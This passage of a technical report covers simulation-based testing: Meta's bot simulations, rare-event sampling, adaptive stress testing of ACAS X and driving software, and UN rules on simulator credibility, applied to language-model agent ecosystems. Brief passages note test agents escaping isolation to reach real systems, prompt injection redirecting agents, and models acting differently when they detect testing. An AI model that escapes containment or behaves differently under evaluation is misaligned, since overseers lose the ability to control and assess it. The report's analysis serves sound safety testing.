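Handwritten tests covered 3.5% of violation types on average, and ALPACAS raised this to 24.1%. It also found bugs in the protection systems and in the testing software. If failures are independent and the platform has no faults, at least one of the 39 tests fails in about 6% of rounds, raising a false alarm.

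The method treats the platform's past behavior as correct, including any long-standing mistakes. The selection may also discard useful tests, because a test that fails every time due to a real fault in the platform looks the same as a badly built test. Tuli and colleagues acknowledge that the selection can disproportionately remove tests of the system's less predictable parts.

### From simulator to digital twin

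By 2021 Facebook's engineers were calling WW a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors one real system and uses data to stay in step with it. *Measurement challenges for cyber cyber digital twins* describes a twin that runs alongside the system it simulates and both draws on and contributes to that system's behaviour. Most digital twins copy a physical object, such as an engine. Ahlgren, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook's Cyber-Cyber and Cyber-Physical Digital Twins*, discuss the less common case of software that simulates other software, which makes the twin harder to distinguish from the original. A 2022 keynote at ICSE, a software engineering conference, presented WW as a twin of Instagram as well as Facebook.

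In *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024) measured what WW adds to ordinary bug-hunting. Meta's Sapienz program explores the company's apps by tapping and scrolling until something crashes. They ran it 2,000 times on each of ten app versions in July and August 2023, comparing new, empty accounts with accounts that WW bots had filled with friends, posts and messages.

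With the filled accounts, Sapienz reached 38% more code and found 560 distinct crashes instead of 260, an increase of 115%. The 560 included every crash it found with the empty accounts over the ten versions. But 266 of the 300 additional crashes were in Facebook for Android. In the other four apps combined, the number rose from 140 to 174, or 24%. A company with a different app might do better to expect a gain closer to 24%.

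Meta also keeps a permanent simulated world, the Test Universe, where employees can take over a test account and try out features by hand. In August 2023 it had 82,177 test accounts, which posted and interacted every day, and more than 21,000 employees had claimed one. Meta's apps had more than 2 billion daily users, and a failure that needs millions of users to develop could not appear in the Test Universe.

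In the crash experiment, the bots only prepared the accounts, and a crash is a fault regardless of how real users behave. The results are therefore good evidence for platform realism but almost none for end-user realism. Neither Tuli and colleagues nor Alshahwan and colleagues compared the simulated effect of a new restriction with its effect on real users, which a company would need to do before relying on the scam example. Their figures also end in 2023, before language-model agents were common on such platforms.

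### Keeping bots and people apart

Engineers can isolate bots by giving them a separate copy of the platform or by restricting them on the real one. Facebook's WW simulation restricts them on the real platform, using privacy rules and the mechanism, the software layer through which bots interact with the platform. Facebook said that its bots could not interact with real users or affect their experience, but this is the company's own claim.

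One planned use of WW was to train bots to break privacy rules, for instance by accessing another bot's private photos. Any hole a bot found in those rules might also give it access to real accounts. The mechanism would then be the remaining barrier, so it should not depend on the same privacy code and should offer no action that can reach a real account.

Bots can also do harm without contacting anyone. They can inflate the company's usage statistics, and a large run can slow down or crash the service. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore let the platform recognise bots to a limited extent, so it can separate their records from real users'.

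A read-only bot cannot change anything on the real platform, but it can still observe users and their data. The ALPACAS template uses only categories and decisions from real complaints, so a bot can post invented content of the right type. Other companies could copy this precaution.

### When the bots are language-model agents

Alshahwan and colleagues suggest that language models could generate test accounts' content and interactions. Such bots could hold a conversation and try scams that no engineer had thought of. They would not necessarily behave more like people, because language-model personas have given quite uniform answers to questions about shredding documents.

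The case for running bots on production code is stronger when the language-model agent is the product. An online marketplace could run its own shopping agent on its real code and simulate only the customers and other companies' agents. A company that sells through the marketplace could not do this, because only the marketplace's owner can run bots on the production code.

The cost depends on how often the bots call a model. If each of the 82,177 accounts in the Test Universe called a model ten times a day, at the average price per call in Qian's replayable economy, the calls would cost about $2,650 a day. Ahlgren and colleagues already considered WW the most compute-intensive testing that Facebook did.

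Language models would also make tests flaky again. Storing their replies helps only until a code change alters what a bot sees. The stored reply then no longer matches the bot's input, and engineers need a new one.

Isolation is also harder with language-model agents. A rule-based bot chooses from a fixed list of actions, but a language-model agent with a browser or the ability to run code may get around the isolation mechanism, and test agents have reached real systems this way. A read-only agent is also less safe than a read-only script, because it can copy a real user's post into its memory or send it to an outside model provider, and a prompt injection in a post can change what it does next. For a first test, it is safer to give such agents invented posts on a separate copy of the platform, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

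## Searching a simulation for rare failures

Some failures are so rare that random simulation runs will almost never produce them. If each run fails with probability p, an estimate of p from n random runs has a relative error of about 1/√(np), so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100/p runs. A failure that happens once in a million runs would therefore take about 100 million runs to estimate. A run of Qian's small replayable economy cost $1.16, so 100 million runs at that price would cost $116 million.

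Rare failures matter to a company with many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that rate, a failure that happens once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Rare-event search methods steer a simulation towards unlikely failures instead of waiting for them.

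### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution that makes failure common, then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the true probability density of scenario x and g(x) is the density the tester samples from, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1[xᵢ fails] × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

The term 1[xᵢ fails] is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. Each run is weighted by the ratio f/g, which is small for scenarios the tester has made much more common than they really are.

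Suppose a system fails when a single disturbance, which follows a bell curve, is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its average. This happens about once in a million runs. The tester keeps the shape of the curve but moves its centre to the threshold, so that half of all runs fail. To correct for the shift, the tester counts a failure right at the threshold as about 0.0000126 of a failure, and one half a standard deviation further out as about a tenth of that. With these weights, roughly 540 runs estimate the failure rate with the 10% error that would otherwise take 100 million runs.

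Importance sampling can also underestimate the probability of failure. If the system also fails when the disturbance is at least 4.75 standard deviations below average, the true probability is two in a million. None of the 540 runs would land on that side, so the estimate would be about half the true value, and the results would not reveal the error. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) notes that it is easy to construct cases in which importance sampling does much worse than ordinary random sampling.

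The cross-entropy method looks for a good sampling distribution automatically. The tester runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them using the same kind of weights, and draws the next batch from it. In the example, a tester who keeps the most extreme tenth of each batch moves the centre from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8, which is past the threshold. The ideal distribution would produce only failures, in their true proportions. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) explains that testers can't use it directly because it depends on the failure probability they are trying to find.

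Splitting copies the runs that get closer to failure, without changing the simulation's probabilities. In a simulated market, the tester might set levels at price falls of 2%, 4% and so on. Whenever a run reaches a level, the program saves its state and starts several copies from there with fresh random numbers. The probability of failure is the product of the chances of getting from each level to the next. If there are six steps, each with a one in ten chance, the probability of failure is one in a million. Under ideal conditions, estimating it with a 10% error takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in all. Real tests need more runs, because copies of the same run share a history. They also need an importance function, which measures how close each state is to failure. According to *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019), finding a good one is a well-known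 and difficult problem.

### A program that learns to cause failures

Adaptive stress testing has a different aim, which is to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search agent that chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the behaviour of other pilots, and learns which ones make the system under test fail. Its reward is

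- R_E, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one;
- log p(x | s), at every step before the end.

Here x is the disturbance the search agent chose, s is the state of the simulation, p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance in that state, and R_E is a constant. The miss distance d measures how far the run was from failing, which lets the search agent distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. Adding the log probabilities gives the log of the product of the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one earns the highest total reward.

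In the sell-off example, suppose 1,000 agents have thresholds spread over 0 to 15%, each sale lowers the price by 0.01%, and a failure is a price fall of more than 10%. Each hour has a 1 in 100 chance of a 1% shock and a 1 in a million chance of a 4% shock. Each hour also has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance that buyers stay away, which doubles the effect of each sale. Let R_E be 100 and let d be ten times the number of percentage points by which the fall is short of 10%.

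| What happens in the hour | Probability | Final fall | Total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | About 99% | 0% | −100.0 |
| 1% shock, buyers present | 1 in 100 | 3% | −74.6 |
| 4% shock, buyers present | 1 in a million | 12% | 86.2 |
| 1% shock, buyers absent | 1 in 100,000 | 21% | 88.5 |

The search agent first learns that a shock brings the market closer to failure, and then that a small shock combined with absent buyers is a more likely cause of a crash than a large shock alone. A tester drawing hours at random would need about 90,000 on average to see one crash. The scale of the rewards matters because, with R_E at 0 and d not multiplied by ten, the uneventful hour would earn more than either crash, and the search agent would learn to do nothing.

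Real simulations have far too many possible sequences to list. Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. At each branching point it usually picks the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that disturbance, N is the number of visits to the branching point and n is the number of times the search has tried the disturbance there. The second term favours options that the search has rarely tried, and c sets how strongly. The system under test can remain a black box. The search picks only the seeds for the simulator's random numbers, and it returns to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds from the start.

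### Near collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to an older system, TCAS. The researchers got the software from the US Federal Aviation Administration while it was still in development and reported their findings to its developers. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

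| Test | Starting positions searched | Runs per search | Searches that found a near collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| Three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |

The search results can't be used as collision rates, because the search chose pilots' manoeuvres to cause trouble and the aircraft started on course for a conflict. A later version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system had near collisions in about 0.02% of one set of about 6 million simulated encounters and about 0.04% of another set of about 75 million. When Lee and colleagues gave random sampling the same computing time as tree search on two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found no near collisions.

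In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction, so a pilot told to climb might be below the other aircraft by then and climb towards it.

The most interesting failure required three aircraft, so a test with two could not have revealed it. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In this failure, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they kept closing in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew this could happen.

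Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS through differential stress testing. They ran two copies of the simulator, one with each system, on the same seeds. The reward was high when one system failed and the other did not. From each of 2,700 starting positions they kept the ten best runs, 27,000 in total. In 28 of these, ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, TCAS alone failed in 39. The 28 runs came from 10 starting positions and the 39 from 22. Counting starting positions is probably the better comparison, because runs from the same start can be variations on one failure. Both counts agree with the larger simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall.

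The search also found that ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS, which spares them unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. A company updating its trading agent could similarly search for conditions in which only the new version sets off a market crash.

### Pedestrians and flight plans

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in a simple driving program as the car approached a pedestrian crossing. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which movements and errors to choose.

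| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning | Who was to blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | Pedestrian |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | Car |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | Pedestrian |

Deep reinforcement learning found more likely collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. The effort each method required is harder to compare, because Koren and colleagues multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to allow for repeated runs. In the second scenario, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far fewer than the neural network used.

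Only the second scenario exposed a fault that engineers could fix: the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues had counted any collision as a failure, and they conclude that only collisions for which the car is responsible should count. Someone testing a negotiating agent has the same problem if the search finds a failed negotiation with a customer who refuses every offer. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) partly addresses this by having a separate planning program attempt the same task. The agent is at fault if the planner can solve the task, and the environment is at fault if no solution exists.

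In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They counted a failure when the reported length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its geometry. They gave each method 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

| Method | Failures found | Run with the first failure |
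| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Existing routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |

Many of the 4,394 failures are near-duplicates, because once the search had found a failure, it looked for more likely versions of it. Many involved the same waypoint twice in a row, though in some the two waypoints were different but very close together. The cross-entropy method did poorly here partly because Moss and colleagues started it from a distribution with very short distances between waypoints, and the failures it found were extremely unlikely under the real distribution. None of the routes in the database contained the combination that caused the fault, so testing an agent only on past cases can miss faults like this one.

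### What a found failure proves

The search records the sequence of events that led to each failure, so the failure can be reproduced. If the search tests the real program, as it did with ACAS X, the failure proves that the program can respond badly to those events. But if the simulator is unrealistic, the events might never happen in practice. Some of the near collisions required a pilot to swerve suddenly towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that such failures are even rarer than their model implies, because real pilots receive an earlier warning about nearby traffic, which the simulator left out.

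The total probability of failure can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose one sequence of events crashes a market with probability 1 in 10 million, while 1,000 other sequences each do so with probability 1 in 100 million. The search will report the single sequence, but the others together are 100 times as likely. Fixing the reported sequence would remove about 1% of the risk. A tester who needs the total probability has to use importance sampling or splitting.

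A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found no near collision, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed it. The 3/n bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure does not apply, because it assumes random runs, and the search chooses its runs based on earlier ones. The simulated ACAS X sensors also had no noise, so no search of this simulation could have found a collision caused by a faulty reading.

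### Carrying the search over to language-model agents

Adaptive stress testing requires a probability for each disturbance. For aircraft, Lee and colleagues took these probabilities from a model based on radar records of American airspace. In a market of language-model agents, the disturbances include messages, and nobody has a comparable record of how likely a customer is to write a particular sentence. The language model that plays the customer assigns a probability to each message, but that probability describes the model, and it shrinks as the message gets longer. If every token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability of one half, a 20-token message has a probability of about one in a million and a 100-token message about one in 10³⁰. A search using these probabilities would therefore favour customers who write unusually short messages.

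Likelihoods are easier to estimate for disturbances that a company can count, such as outages, delays and price shocks. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tests groups of language-model agents by crashing some of them, corrupting their prompts and garbling the messages between them. It chooses each type of prompt corruption with equal probability, which is enough for comparing designs under the same faults, but a search for likely failures would need frequencies from a company's own incident records. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests planting a malfunctioning agent in the simulation, but the likelihood of such an agent would be harder to estimate.

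Some testers search for failures without considering how likely they are. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026), one language-model agent tries to break another with tactics such as emotional manipulation and challenges to its authority, and a third judges the result. This can show that a failure is possible, but *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others that will occur. It instead forecasts the risk at larger scale from how readily a sample of queries produces the bad behaviour. This method works only if future queries resemble the sample.

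Researchers have also adapted importance sampling and splitting to single language models, where failures can come from the model's random choice of words. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a model to produce a rare output more often, then weighted each result by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. For outputs rarer than one in 10 million, this took on average over 800 times less computation than random sampling, including training. With 128 samples per estimate, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value, accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

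These tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most of the rare outputs were particular tokens in texts of up to 50 tokens. Longer interactions are much harder because the weight is a product over all tokens. If the altered model makes each token 1% less likely than the original does, the weight is about 1.65 for a 50-token text but exceeds 10⁴³ for a simulated market in which agents write 10,000 tokens. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which a company will not have for a competitor's agent.

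Liu and colleagues used a form of splitting instead. Their program pauses partway through generating many answers, groups similar ones, then copies answers in groups with few members and drops some from crowded groups. It adjusts the weights so that the estimate is correct on average, regardless of how the answers are grouped. For a toxic story that a small model wrote about 12 times in a million, the best version needed about half as many samples as random sampling. When the program grouped unfinished stories only by how toxic they already were, it needed 2.6 times as many, because an early score is a poor predictor of how a story will end. A market test that measured progress by how far the price had fallen could have the same problem, since a market with closely packed thresholds looks calm until the first shock.

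Despite this modest gain, splitting seems better suited than importance sampling to a whole ecosystem. The program can save every agent's memory and the state of the market, then continue several copies with newly generated replies. Splitting doesn't require the models' weights or the likelihood of any message, but the estimated failure rate still depends on how realistic the simulated customers are. None of these studies estimates how often a group of interacting agents fails, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy" even for single models.

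Cost is the other obstacle. A search of 2,000 runs would cost about $2,300 at the per-run price of Qian's simulated economy, and one search from each of 100 starting points would cost $232,000. A comparison as large as the ACAS X and TCAS test, with 2,700 starting points, 3,000 rounds of search and two simulators, would cost nearly $19 million. Replay is also less reliable. A hosted model may produce a different output the second time, so a scenario that caused a crash once has to be rerun several times to find out whether it usually does.

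A cheaper approach is to search a fast imitation of the market, in which fitted formulas like Itkin's replace the language models, and then rerun the worst scenarios with the real agents. Rerunning 50 scenarios ten times each would cost about $580. Any crash that recurs in those reruns involves the real agents' decisions. However, the search will miss crashes that start with an unusual reply, because the fitted formulas smooth out such replies.

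## Simulation as accepted safety evidence in driving and aviation

Car and aviation regulators already accept simulated tests as part of the evidence that an automated system is safe. Serious accidents are so rare that developers cannot drive or fly enough before release to measure how often they happen.

### How far a test car would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND research institute, worked out how long such a measurement would take for driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. If a car has a chance R of getting through a mile without a fatal crash, its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, its developer needs

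n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a death. With R = 1 − 1.09/100,000,000 and C = 95%, n is 275 million miles. (The 3/n bound for simulation runs without a failure comes from the same arithmetic.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than putting an upper bound on it. To estimate the rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

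The table extends these formulas to injuries, to a test in which one person dies, and to a fleet of 8,000 cars. China and the United States had that many robotaxis combined after 2025, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

| What the test should show | Miles | 100 cars | 8,000 cars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury rate no worse than people's, with no injuries in the test | 3.9 million | 65 days | Under a day |
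| Death rate no worse than people's, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 57 days |
| The same, with one death in the test | 435 million | 20 years | 91 days |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 5 years |

The last column is optimistic, because real robotaxis stop to charge and wait for passengers, and the 8,000 cars run different companies' software. Those cars are also already on the road, so their driving can confirm that a system is safe only after its release, too late to help decide whether to release it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods as well, and that some uncertainty would remain even then.

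### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are switched on. It passed the same technical rules twice, once for each of the two international treaties on vehicle standards.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a treaty of 1958, whose members accept one another's approvals. A United Nations (2026) notice told governments about it on 30 July. The regulation takes effect after six months, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the members object. (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about a month after the vote, which the treaty's procedure does not allow.)

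The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States, Canada and China. It entered the treaty's registry on the day of the vote, according to *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026), on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation has no common starting date because each country decides whether to write it into national law. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly will not do so.

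Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the vehicle's whole life, and submit it to audits. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it may drive). The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. After release, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and revise their list of hazards accordingly. Each vehicle must record safety data.

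Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out at a crossing. As evidence, it might offer 10,000 simulated crossings, 200 track tests with a moving dummy, and several million miles of driving on real roads. The simulated crossings support the claim only if the simulated car detects people and brakes as the real one does, so the safety case also needs a claim that the simulator is accurate, backed by its own evidence.

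The rules contain few numbers. Sidley reports that the January draft set no quantitative performance requirements, and quotes its provision that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to define that driver, and would not presume any approach better than another. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

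This flexibility lets one set of rules cover very different vehicles, but it leaves much to each authority's judgement. In a paper of September 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, Britain listed requirements that the regulation gives authorities no specific way to assess. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, called the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

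### What a credibility assessment examines

The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. As Sidley describes the draft, authorities need to understand a simulator and its limits well enough to rely on its results. They can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Such assessments predate the 2026 rules. The EU set criteria for results from virtual tools in its 2022 rules on automated driving, and the United Nations added an annex on the subject to its driver assistance regulation. These schemes divide credibility into five properties, shown here for a simulation of emergency braking.

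| Property | What the assessor asks |
| --- | --- |
| Capability | Which speeds, road surfaces and weather can the tool represent? |
| Accuracy | How close are its braking distances to those measured on a track? |
| Correctness | Are the code and the input data free of errors? |
| Usability | Do the engineers have the right training, and does someone control changes to the tool? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it cover the conditions in which the car will drive? |

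A model that is accurate under some conditions can still be unfit for a particular test. Braking distance is roughly v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the grip of the tyres on the road and g the acceleration of gravity. At 50 km/h, a car needs 12.3 metres to stop on a dry road with a μ of 0.8, and 19.7 metres on a wet road with a μ of 0.5. A simulator that uses 0.8 for both roads will match tests on a dry track, but on the wet road it can show the car stopping before it reaches a pedestrian whom the real car would hit.

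*A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (Braun, Steimle et al., 2024) proposes a way to check automatically whether a simulation model is suitable for a given test. Each model has a "contract" that states its validity domain, meaning the operating conditions under which it is valid enough, and the accuracy it guarantees under those conditions. Each test case has a contract stating the conditions and accuracy it needs. Software compares the two contracts before the test. For a test in the rain, for example, it would reject a braking model whose contract covers only dry roads. Monitors can also raise an alarm during a run if the simulation leaves the validity domain.

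Braun and colleagues add that models can affect one another when they run together, so the combined simulation may be invalid even if each model is valid. They also stress that credibility is a matter of belief, so good evidence of validity can support it but never establish it objectively.

The approval authority can run its own tests. Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let it run them virtually, within the limits of what the tool can represent. But if it used the manufacturer's simulator, its results would contain the same errors as the manufacturer's.

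People on the road are the hardest part to simulate. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (Izquierdo Gonzalo, Salinas Maldonado and colleagues, 2022) compares simulation, track tests and public-road tests. Simulation can cover ordinary, critical and very rare situations, but its other road users do not behave like real ones. Track tests use real cars but also dummies, and manufacturers can tune their cars to the small, fixed set of tests. Public roads have real people but mostly produce ordinary situations. None of the three methods shows how real people behave in rare, dangerous situations, where a car's ability to predict their behavior matters most.

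### Whether simulated and real tests agree

A simulator that is too easy hides real failures and creates false confidence, while other inaccuracies raise false alarms. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Earlier experiments found that different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and that failures found in simulation carried over only partly to physical vehicles.

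Of the 235 studies, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, mostly by making scenarios, traffic and sensor images more realistic. Although 94% reported some validation or measurement, only 61 studies, about a quarter, used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that making a simulation more realistic does not by itself show that simulated and real tests will have the same verdict. They want researchers to find out which differences change a verdict.

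A simulator can match real-world results in nearly every scenario and still miss every failure. If a real car would fail 10 of 1,000 scenarios and the simulator passes it in all of them, the results match 99% of the time. The useful figures are the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and the share of its reported failures that also occur in reality.

In 2020 the robotaxi company Waymo published counts of real and simulated collisions from 6.1 million miles of driving in the Phoenix area, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. Whenever the operator took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation.

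The simulation made the count more complete, since leaving out the 29 simulated contacts would have credited the software with avoiding contacts that the operators prevented. But nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so those 29 depend on Waymo's model of how the car and the other road users would have moved. Checking whether the simulator reproduces the 18 real contacts would test that model more directly.

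### How aviation judges a collision-avoidance system

Aviation has used simulation in this way for much longer. To evaluate a collision-avoidance system such as TCAS or ACAS X, testers begin with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach one another. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted such models to radar recordings of American airspace. The models give the probabilities of different altitudes, speeds, climb rates and turns, and of how these change from second to second. Testers can then generate millions of encounters that resemble recorded traffic, including dangerous ones that the radar may never have captured.

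The testers simulate each encounter twice, once with the system and once without, and count near mid-air collisions. The result is the

risk ratio = near collisions with the system / near collisions without it

Suppose a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near collisions without a collision avoidance system. With the system, 150 of those remain and its instructions cause 50 new ones, so the risk ratio is 200 / 2,000 = 0.1. Testers examine the 50 new ones separately, because a system that steers safe aircraft into danger may be unacceptable even if it prevents far more accidents than it causes.

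Errors that affect the counts both with and without the system tend to cancel in the ratio. If the encounter model makes dangerous approaches twice as common as they really are, both counts double and the ratio stays at 0.1. An error that affects only the count with the system changes the ratio. If pilots ignore one instruction in ten, and those encounters then unfold as if there were no system, the ratio rises to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

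In the two sets of simulated ACAS X encounters mentioned earlier, the choice of encounters affected the near-collision rate far more than chance did. The first set had a rate of 0.02% among 6 million encounters, or roughly 1,200 near collisions, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 6% by the RAND formula. The second had a rate of about 0.04% among 75 million encounters, or roughly 30,000 near collisions, which reduces the error to about 1%. The second rate is around twice the first, and more runs of either set would not have revealed the effect of choosing different encounters. These percentages are also not risk ratios, which would require the matching counts for aircraft without the system.

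In flight trials, test crews fly planned encounters to check that the sensors, the software and the pilots' responses work as the simulation assumes. These trials can't measure the risk, because at a near-collision rate of 0.04%, 200 flown encounters would produce 0.08 near collisions on average. Searches such as the adaptive stress testing of ACAS X find examples of possible failures but don't estimate how often they occur.

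Even so, real accidents have exposed cases that simulations left out. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had told one crew to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the other crew descended as TCAS instructed. A simulation in which every pilot follows TCAS would not include this encounter. A later version of TCAS improved how it reverses its instructions when an encounter develops badly.

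### Agent ecosystems under the same conditions

Regulators could accept these simulations because the physics was known, the surroundings had been recorded, the system had a limited job, and authorities kept monitoring it after approval. Aviation also had an agreed measure of success. Agent ecosystems only partly meet these conditions.

Driving and aviation simulations rely on physics that engineers can measure, such as how a tyre grips or an aircraft climbs, and that doesn't change during a test. Some parts of an agent ecosystem are as dependable, such as an exchange's matching rules or a platform's own code, and a simulation can copy them exactly or run the real thing. But the outcome depends mostly on the agents' decisions. No known equation describes how language models behave, and they may act differently when they detect that they are being tested. Driving regulators have begun to face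 a similar problem. In October 2026 Japan proposed discussing systems in which a single AI model does the whole driving task, because engineers struggle to reproduce its decisions or trace the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Recorded radar data remain useful for testing a new collision-avoidance system because aircraft fly as they did in the recordings until the system acts, shortly before a possible collision. A trading or negotiating agent, by contrast, affects other participants from its first message, and they adapt to it. A company's records of suppliers bargaining with its staff may therefore be a poor guide to how they would bargain with its agent. Small trials with real suppliers could provide better records.

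ACAS X has a limited job, choosing among a few vertical manoeuvres over less than a minute. A company can limit its agent's job too. Pactum's agents, for example, negotiate within fixed limits. But limiting each agent does not limit the group. In the sell-off example, the market can still crash even though each agent sells only once. An operational design domain for that market would have to cap the number of agents, and only a party that can count them all could enforce the cap.

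A risk ratio carries over fairly easily to tests of AI agents. Testers could run a simulated market with and without the new agents, using the same shocks, and compare how often it crashes, though they would first have to agree on what counts as a crash. In other settings even the goal is open to dispute, as it was for the alliance in the simulated GPU queue. The UN driving rules show that regulators can go ahead without an agreed number, but whoever writes the safety case then has to define and defend a measure.

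After approval, an agent ecosystem can deteriorate without any single event to report, whereas people usually notice a car or aircraft collision. Indicators that warn of a failure in advance would help. The European Commission tested such indicators for driving on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88.3% of the time.

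The feedback factor could serve this purpose for the sell-off. If an outside shock of 0.1% ends as a 0.2% fall in the market, the factor is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. If later shocks of the same size end as 0.5% falls, the factor has reached 0.8, and the operator can act before it reaches 1. Separating the outside shock from the agents' response is difficult because price records alone do not distinguish them. An operator would need to know which sales came from agents, much as aviation investigators need a record of the system's messages to each crew.

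## Simulating agents that belong to many companies

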